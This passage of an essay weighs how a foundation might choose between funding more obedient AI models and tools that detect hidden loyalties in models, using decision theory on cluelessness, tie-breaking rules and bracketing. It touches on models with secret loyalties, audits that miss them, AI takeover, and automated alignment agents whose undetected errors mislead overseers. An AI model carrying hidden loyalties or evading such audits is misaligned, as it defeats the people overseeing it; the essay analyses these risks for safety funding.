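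The review must also be able to end the grant. By then the foundation will know the researchers and may not want to dismiss them, so it should write down in advance which findings would make it stop funding the work. Another drawback of short grants is that good researchers may prefer a job that lasts longer than a year.

Researchers can also restrict who sees their results. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing some alignment findings only with groups working to reduce risks, if the findings could also speed up AI capabilities. They think national AI safety institutes could help arrange this. Researchers who keep a finding private can still publish it later.

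Secrecy gives an advantage to whoever has access to the research. If only a few AI companies and one government institute have access to grant A's results, the foundation has given a better means of control to those who already direct AI systems, and outsiders cannot check how they use it. For grant B, secrecy might stop people who build hidden loyalties from learning how to evade the tests, but it would also keep the tools from journalists, foreign regulators and independent auditors, who are among the people the grant is meant to help. A fixed release date would limit the insiders' advantage, and so would giving access to auditors who don't work for a company or the executive.

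Suppose that another team releases A's method during the pilot with probability s, and that the method then has its effects regardless of what the foundation does. A perfect pilot now saves only 0.06 × (1 − s) units and still loses 0.03, so it is worthwhile only if s is below one half.

Some delays avoid one irreversible loss but risk another. The OECD notes that waiting for better science on global warming avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but lets warming continue. Postponing grant A might avoid strengthening a future dictator, but would leave less time to prevent an AI takeover. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* raises the possibility that alignment will need a lot of labour fast, when human researchers are slow and few. If the loss from delay is 0.06 units instead of 0.03, the benefit of even a perfect pilot would only offset that loss.

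Research into the sign itself has an advantage over a pilot for a single grant, because many grants may depend on the same doubtful step. A study of whether regulators can run their own AI systems would help the foundation judge A and every later application that promises to help regulators. The study is much easier to justify when its cost is spread over ten such decisions. The foundation can also keep funding clearly useful projects during the study and delay only the doubtful ones.

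### When AI agents do the research

The time gained by delaying research depends on how quickly others can do the same work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that do alignment research by themselves. Five agents, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on one failure at a time, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistakes. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes applying it to a small open model and received scores on public tests. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures studied and also worked on tests the agents had never seen.

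Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to devise methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, which suggests they did not need human direction on problems of this kind.

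This changes the case for grant A. Tests of how well a model follows instructions already exist, and Chen and colleagues used one to check that their methods did no damage. If agents can improve scores on such tests cheaply, companies may find A's method without the foundation's money. The grant would then do less good and less harm. If it makes only a tenth of the difference assumed earlier, its total is either +0.028 or −0.012 units. Finding out which total is right is worth at most 0.006 units, so a pilot would hardly justify the staff time.

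Withholding a result would also delay other teams less. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announces that the company has released the software that runs the agents, so another team might rediscover an unpublished method within days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier experiment in which nine agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They closed nearly all of the remaining performance gap in five days for about $18,000. Evidence about politics arrives no faster than before. Agents can try 150 training methods in two days, but it may take years to see whether courts use a new auditing tool.

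Grants could still make a large difference on problems where no test measures progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers limits alignment research, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents take over the measurable problems, people can work on the rest, including the question of who gains power from a technique. The foundation would then do better to fund that work than improvements in test scores.

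Alignment might also improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on it is harder to get. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when AI systems work for days at a time, which makes experiments slow and expensive. If alignment did lag, each month of delay in safety research would do more harm, even though agents had made the simpler parts of that research easy.

If agents also do the research into the sign, a foundation may trust the results too much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks where people find it hard to judge the output, even agents with no wish to deceive could make systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice, leaving people wrongly confident. Forecasts about power are hard to judge in this way. Suppose the foundation believes an automated pilot for A is right 90% of the time, when it is really right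 60% of the time. The foundation expects 0.09 units from using the pilot but gets 0.03, and would have done better to fund A at once.

### Society's ability to correct mistakes

Some people apply the same reasoning to society as a whole. Nobody can foresee all the effects of powerful AI, so they want to preserve people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Guest and colleagues make the narrower recommendation that people remain able to restrict or withdraw an AI system after its release, in case evidence of serious alignment problems emerges.

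Entrenched power looks especially bad on this view. Suppose a mistaken policy does one unit of harm a year. If voters can replace the government after four years, the policy does 4 units of harm, but if a ruler whom nobody can remove keeps it for forty years, it does 40. This is true even if the ruler is no crueller or less competent than the elected government. A ruler who silences critics may also never learn that the policy is failing.

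The argument assumes that later decisions will tend to be better. The power to reverse a bad law can also be used to reverse a good one, so its value depends on whether people will be better informed and reasonably well-meaning when they use it. Keeping options open can also require closing some of them, as when a constitution forbids a president to cancel elections so that voters keep many other options.

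The argument also does not automatically favour one of the foundation's grants. It counts against both an AI takeover and a dictatorship, and A may make one of them less likely and the other more likely. The case for A therefore depends on which would be more permanent, and nobody has good evidence on that. B is more directly connected to correcting mistakes, because people cannot correct a hidden loyalty they never find.

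### Whether learning helps at all

DiGiovanni doubts that keeping options open gives altruists a reliable aim. Capacity-building strategies, which he discusses, try to give people with one's own values more money, influence or knowledge so that they can act better later. Seeking influence has side effects. For example, helping the United States win the AI race might strengthen liberal democracy, but it might also increase the risk of misaligned AI. Even quiet strategies could backfire. Someone who saves money for future projects might inspire others to save money they would have spent on urgent, valuable work. Someone who studies a project might be drawn into it and neglect better work. If nobody can weigh such effects against the benefits, the sign of capacity-building's overall effect is unknown too.

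During the EA Forum's discussion of cluelessness in August 2026, K. Kirdan replied that this would make even basic learning unjustified, including attempts to become less clueless. Learning sometimes goes wrong in every field, but people still have good reason to do it, and Kirdan could not see why impartial altruism should be so different. Kirdan accepted that the question was harder than it first appeared, partly because learning takes time and partly because new information can widen an imprecise credence. For example, suppose the foundation's credence that a ministry will misuse a tool ranges from 10% to 90%, and someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. If a reliable source then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the ministry will misuse the tool, the foundation's credence in heads widens from 50% to the same 10% to 90% range.

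DiGiovanni accepts the conclusion that Kirdan finds absurd. In the same EA Forum thread, Michael St Jules asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever done anything that he should have preferred for its total consequences, such as thinking a little more about how a project might backfire. DiGiovanni answered "I think no", because in his view unintended effects on the far future dwarf everything else. Kirdan's reply shows how much people would have to give up if they accepted DiGiovanni's argument, but it doesn't show which premise is false. The reply has more force for a foundation with a ten-year goal, because the foundation can observe many of the side effects of learning within that time.

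*The learning trap* (2026), a competition essay written by the AI model Claude Fable 5, tests the value of learning in simulations. In one, agents repeatedly choose one of ten projects of unknown value or do nothing. An agent that acted only when a project looked good even on its worst estimate never acted in 300 runs, so it never learned anything. Another agent had the same imprecise credences but picked at random among the options those credences permitted, and it did about as well as an agent with precise probabilities. But when the simulation gave no feedback, a best guess did no better than a coin toss.

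In the essay's third model, an agent can stay with a familiar activity worth 1 unit per step or try an unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar activity is good, it brings 2 units per step from then on. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 units once and goes back. With T steps left, trying it is worthwhile if the probability that it is good exceeds roughly

50 / (50 + T)

This threshold is about 84% with 10 steps left and 9% with 500. An agent with plenty of time should therefore explore even if its probability could be anywhere from 15% to 90%.

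DiGiovanni objected that nobody knows T, and that one has to discover all the new considerations that could change the sign, not just some of them. Uncertainty about T matters even for a foundation with a ten-year goal, for which T is the number of later decisions that new knowledge can still improve. If a small group may soon use obedient AI to entrench itself, few such decisions remain, and the foundation should spend less time on pilots. The model also assumes that the agent survives its worst mistake and can return to what it did before, which is true of an unpublished first year of research but not of a published technique.

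## Simple rules for breaking near-ties

A foundation that cannot wait to learn more may still want to give power effects some weight. One proposal is to rank projects by their direct merits, such as safety benefit, cost and the applicants' competence, and to consider power effects only when two projects are close. A bad forecast about power then does limited damage, because it can only change the order of projects with similar merits.

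In the illustrative figures, grant A, for more obedient models, has a safety benefit of 0.20 units and grant B, for tools that detect hidden loyalties, has 0.10, so the grants aren't close. To test tie-breaking rules, suppose a closer look raises B's safety benefit to 0.19.

### Three rules and a hard case

Suppose, as a harder test of the rules, that a third team wants to publish a study of how a small group could use AI to seize power, so that legislators and companies can guard against it. Plotters might also learn from the study. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) mentions this kind of backfire, in which drawing attention to catastrophic risks shows bad actors new ways to cause harm.

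One rule is to prefer tools that outsiders can use. It favours B over A if the grant's terms give the tools to courts and independent auditors. It also favours the study, which anyone can read, because the rule doesn't distinguish outsiders who check a controller from outsiders who want to become one. A narrower version would prefer tools that overseers can use and that offer little to anyone seeking control. That version doesn't favour the study just because anyone can read it, but the board has to judge how much a plotter would learn from it.

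Another rule is to prefer results that need no privileged access to a model, such as access to its weights or its training. An engineer can usually tell from the application whether a proposal passes. The rule counts against A, whose method only a model's developer could use, and in favour of the study. B passes if its tool only sends prompts to a model, but not if the tool reads the model's internal activity. However, Kwon and colleagues reported that audits limited to inputs and outputs miss secret loyalties, so the rule might favour a tool that every auditor can run over one that works. A law giving auditors access to weights would remove most of the reason for the rule.

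The last rule, which guards against partiality, is to prefer work one would still support if a rival controlled the system. An American board that likes A because American companies lead the field would have to imagine a Chinese company in the lead, with models that obey it more exactly. The board might still support A, since an AI takeover that began in China would harm Americans too. The study does badly under this rule because a rival that already had the best systems could use it as a manual. The verdict on B depends on the rival, since the board will want outsiders to audit a rival company's models, but if the rival is a government, audits might weaken a company that could have resisted it. A board can therefore get the answer it wants by choosing the rival, so it should try at least one company and one government.

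The narrower rule about overseers is probably the best default, because people are better at predicting who will use research than at predicting its political results. Imagining a rival is a useful check on that default, and is the only one of the three original rules that catches the problem with the study.

### How close counts as a tie

Suppose one project leads by g units on direct merits, and power effects will shift the comparison by d units, with equal probability in either direction. If d is smaller than g, power effects can't change the choice. If d is larger, they reverse the order half the time, and a foundation that knew this would gain d − g by switching. Finding out the direction is therefore worth

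(d − g) / 2

With A at 0.20 and B at 0.19, g is 0.01. If d is 0.03, the answer is worth 0.01 units. A foundation that would pay $1 million for A's 0.20 units should spend at most $50,000 on finding the answer, and less if the inquiry might get it wrong. If d is only 0.012, the limit is $5,000, or perhaps a few days of staff time. The foundation should toss a coin to settle an exact tie between projects with almost no power effects, but when the effects are large and uncertain, it should analyze the tie more than almost any other choice.

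Whether two projects are close enough to count as tied depends on how much difference power effects could make, so no fixed margin suits every pair. In the original figures, A leads by 0.10 on safety, but B leads by 0.18 on power at the midpoints of the foundation's ranges. A foundation that trusted those midpoints but treated only safety gaps below 0.05 as ties would fund A and give up 0.08 units. The modest proposal makes sense for such a foundation only if estimating power effects costs more than it gains, or if the estimates are likely to be rationalizations.

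The foundation could ask several reviewers to score each proposal's direct merits without seeing any argument about power, and declare a near-tie if they disagree about the order. Near-ties would then be common. Baig and colleagues estimated that people match experts' labels on only 77% of pairs of safety proposals. The foundation should define a near-tie before scoring begins, because a board that wants the lower-scoring proposal can otherwise call any gap a near-tie.

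A fixed margin can also make the foundation's choices inconsistent. Suppose applications A, B and C have direct merits of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.14, the foundation treats gaps of up to 0.04 as ties, and power effects favour C most and A least. In pairwise comparisons, B beats A and C beats B on power effects, but A beats C on merit, so the ranking is circular. If the foundation considers all three together and keeps those within 0.04 of the best, it funds B. If A then withdraws, it funds C instead, although nothing about B or C has changed.

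Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, shows that this kind of inconsistency can arise when a method uses a secondary criterion to settle choices that the primary ones leave open. Such methods can violate basic contraction consistency, which requires that an option worth choosing from a long list still be worth choosing after other options drop out. Herlitz suggests formal limits on what may serve as the secondary criterion. A foundation that has numbers for everything can avoid the problem more easily by giving power effects a small weight and adding them to every project's score, because a ranking by total score can't be circular.

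### When a small bonus settles nothing

If two grants are equally good, a small improvement to one settles the choice, but it may not if the grants are incomparable. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes someone who has no preference between two things and still has none when either is slightly improved, even though they prefer the improved version to the original. Hare calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening".

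A foundation with imprecise credences is in this position. Suppose B gains 0.02 units because courts will certainly use its tools. If the totals vary independently, A's total minus B's still ranges from −0.40 to +0.20, so either could be better. The bonus would have to reach 0.22 units to settle the choice. That is more than A's entire safety benefit, so it could hardly count as a tie-breaker.

If the same conditions drive both totals, the 0.02 units are enough, because A is never ahead by more than 0.02. If the totals are independent, the tie-breaking proposal works for a funder who has precise best guesses, but it needs another defence for a funder who doesn't.

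Grants can still be comparable even though safety and power have no common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that people can correctly judge one thing to be better than another without being able to measure how much better it is. For example, a project that is better on both safety and power is better overall.

Some philosophers doubt that things are ever incomparable in value. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) shows that, given plausible background assumptions, two attractive principles conflict if some things are incomparable. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is roughly that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

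The principles can conflict. Suppose two cities will each get a library or a park, which are incomparable for any city. Under the first plan, a coin toss decides whether both cities get libraries or both get parks. Under the second, one city gets a slightly better library and the other a slightly better park, and the toss decides which city gets which. Everyone has a reason to prefer the second plan, because it gives each city the same even chance of a library or a park, but with a better version of either. Yet no outcome of the second plan is better than any outcome of the first, because one city would always have a park instead of a library, or a library instead of a park.

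Even if this argument persuades people to give up incomparability of value, it doesn't make the tie-breaker work for grants A and B. The foundation might be able to rank every possible future and still be unable to rank the grants, because it cannot say how likely each future is. Incomparability that comes from imprecise credences has problems of its own, such as the odd behaviour with sealed envelopes in Hare's other puzzle. *Hard Choices Made Harder* starts from that puzzle. Its author thinks ambivalence of this kind is ubiquitous, but the paper derives a handful of plausible constraints that no decision theory for ambivalent people can satisfy together, so accepting incomparability means giving up at least one of them.

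### Following a rule without knowing that it works

The foundation could instead defend the tie-breaker as a sensible way to decide, without claiming that it picks the better grant. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, distinguish substantive rationality, which concerns the decision itself, from procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reaches it. They argue that for people who are clueless about the distant future, heuristics that simplify or ignore long-term effects are often a rational way to avoid both paralysis and endless deliberation over ordinary choices. On this view, the board could reasonably follow the rule about overseers when two grants are hard to rank, even if it can't show that B is better than A.

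In *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni asks why such rules should lead to good results when the main problem is what people haven't thought of. One of the two arguments he finds in Thorstad and Mogensen's paper is that people can sometimes tell which procedures are effective before they have any theory. DiGiovanni considers such judgements extremely unreliable when the results lie in the distant future.

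The other argument is statistical. A prediction method's expected squared error, apart from noise that no method can remove, is

bias² + variance

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and variance measures how much predictions change with the particular data used to make them. Suppose an elaborate method has no bias and a variance of 9, while a simple rule has a bias of 1 and a variance of 2. The simple rule's expected squared error is 3, a third of the elaborate method's. A simple rule can thus predict better than an elaborate method when there is little data. DiGiovanni replies that this trade-off is irrelevant when the model is wrong because it leaves out things nobody has considered. If the simple rule's bias were really 4, its expected squared error would be 18, and nobody would know unless they could compare its predictions with what happened.

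The reply has less force against a foundation with a ten-year goal, because the foundation can record whether tools that outsiders could use reached courts and legislatures, and drop the rule if they didn't. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, claims that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpected good outcomes. DiGiovanni similarly argues that even if this is true of everyday life, it needs a further argument to apply to the distant future.

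A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important attribute, and no advantage on a lesser one can make up for a difference there. For example, a shopper who puts quality first will buy the best item at any price. *Lexicographic decision rule* reports that such rules have sometimes matched or beaten complex statistical methods, including random forests. But testing a rule's accuracy requires cases with known answers, and nobody has a collection of research grants with known effects on power. Applicants will also respond to the foundation's rule. If it rewards tools that outsiders can use, a company can publish a weak version of its method and keep the better one private.

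The distinction between procedure and result would also justify other rules equally well. If the board may use a simple rule to avoid endless deliberation, ignoring power effects altogether would be simpler and work just as well. To justify the rule about overseers in particular, the foundation needs evidence that the rule tends to help them.

### Bracketing

Bracketing means setting aside the effects one is clueless about, which changes what the foundation compares. Kollin and colleagues, who include DiGiovanni, start with Mogensen's example of a choice between funding bednets and granting wishes to critically ill children. They suppose that bednets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 30% if the donor pays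 for the wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% for bednets, because saving lives affects the population.

The wish then has an expected total of 6 units, and the expected total for the bednets is anywhere from −60 to +15, so neither is better. Only the effect on future generations is unclear, and without it the bednets are better by 10 to 1.

Kollin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers beneficiaries one at a time, sets aside those for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for sets of beneficiaries for which the combined effects can be compared, but where adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear. One option ranks above another if it is at least as good for all of these sets and better for at least one. Both methods favour the bednets, but they can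 disagree in other cases. The next table uses numbers from the paper, where the unknown event is a change of government whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Units of benefit | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project X, government changes | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Project X, government stays | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Project Y, government changes | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
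| Project Y, government stays | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Project Y does more good whatever happens, but it is unclear which project is better for Group 2 or for Group 3. Bottom-up bracketing ignores both groups and picks X because of the single unit that Group 1 gains. Top-down bracketing starts with everyone together, where the comparison is clear, and picks Y. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason. It can still leave a choice open, because the largest sets of people for whom the comparison is clear may favour different options.

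#### Rankings that go round in a circle

Both forms of bracketing can produce circular rankings, as the fixed margin did. Suppose project P gives one group 2 units whatever happens, and gives another group 2 units if the government changes and 10 if it stays. The corresponding figures are 1, 20 and 2 for project Q, and 0, 10 and 20 for project R. It is unclear whether P or Q is better for the second group, so the comparison depends only on the first group, and P wins. Q beats R in the same way. But R is better than P for the second group in both cases, by more than the first group loses, so R beats P.

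Kollin and colleagues answer that bracketing can guide choice without ranking options as better or worse, so it need not obey the logic of "better than". When the comparisons are circular, they suggest rejecting an option only if some alternative beats it and also beats everything that option beats. Under this rule, all three projects are permissible.

A circular ranking can also lead people to trade what they have for something worse. Someone who starts with P and expects to exchange it for Q later might accept a slightly worse version of P now, because it still ranks above Q. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by having the person first discard every plan that is clearly worse than another workable plan when all the consequences count, and only then apply bracketing to the plans that remain. This rules out the worse version of P, because the person could end up with R, which is clearly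 better. Bracketing then picks Q over R.

This answers the charge that bracketing must lead to sure losses. But Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that they have found the best version of bracketing for choices made in sequence. Their version may fail to recommend gathering information that would change which effects are unclear, even when gathering it seems sensible. A foundation considering a pilot study faces this kind of choice.

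The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a more basic objection to principles of this kind. If it is unclear which option is better for one person, the reasons on each side do not balance exactly, so a small reason concerning someone else need not settle the choice. In Hedden's words, "there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question, because in bottom-up bracketing a person for whom the comparison is unclear provides no reason either way. They accept that they still have to justify that view, and appeal mainly to bracketing's sensible verdicts in cases like the bednets. Someone who doesn't share those intuitions has little reason to accept the view.

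### Which power effects to set aside

If bracketing is acceptable, it repairs the tie-breaker, because a small bonus can settle a choice once the unclear effects are set aside. But it doesn't automatically support the critics who want to leave power effects out. Suppose the foundation divides each grant's power effect into an immediate part, which it can assess from who will have access to the results, and a later part, which consists of political reactions.

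| Illustrative figures (units) | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance of AI takeover | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Immediate effect on controllers and overseers | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Later political reactions | −0.24 to +0.16 | −0.08 to +0.12 |

The totals are the same as before. A critic can treat all power effects as one item whose direction is unclear, set it aside, and fund A because it leads 0.20 to 0.10. A supporter of distributional reasoning can set aside only the later reactions and fund B because it leads 0.14 to 0.12. B's lead of 0.02 units was too small to matter when the comparison included those reactions, but now it decides the choice.

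The supporter has the better case if the immediate effects are clear, since bracketing gives no reason to discard what one knows. The critic would have to show that even the immediate advantage to controllers is in doubt, not just the later politics. But supporters can also abuse the method by counting only the clear harm that A does by helping companies. They must also count any clear good that it does by helping regulators.

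Kollin and colleagues, however, mainly divide consequences by the person affected, not by the kind of effect. An AI takeover and a dictatorship would largely harm the same people, so a critic who divides consequences by person can't keep A's effect on takeover and drop its effect on dictatorship. Kollin and colleagues also allow divisions by short periods of a person's life or by regions of space and time, but this helps the critic only if the two disasters would happen at different times. They suggest that one could extend bracketing to kinds of reasons, and both sides in the dispute over A and B would need such an extension.

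Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with clear near-term benefits over attempts to shape the distant future. They think people are clueless about whether their actions will prevent or cause a lock-in. If AI takeover counts as a lock-in, A's main benefit is left out of the comparison along with its power effects. The foundation would then compare grants only by the good or harm they clearly do in the next few years, and by that measure it might do better to buy bednets.

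*Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni 2025) applies the idea to whole moral views. If a view that counts only total consequences cannot rank A and B, the foundation sets that view aside and decides using its other moral views. It might then fund B because it thinks companies shouldn't sell models with secret loyalties. The result can depend on whether the foundation counts, say, honesty and loyalty to colleagues as one moral view or two. One contributor to the EA Forum's week on cluelessness argued that the method needs a rule for dividing views, and that adding one defeats DiGiovanni's case for near-term causes. Until there is a convincing rule, a foundation that uses bracketing should decide how to divide effects or values before it works out which grant the division favours.
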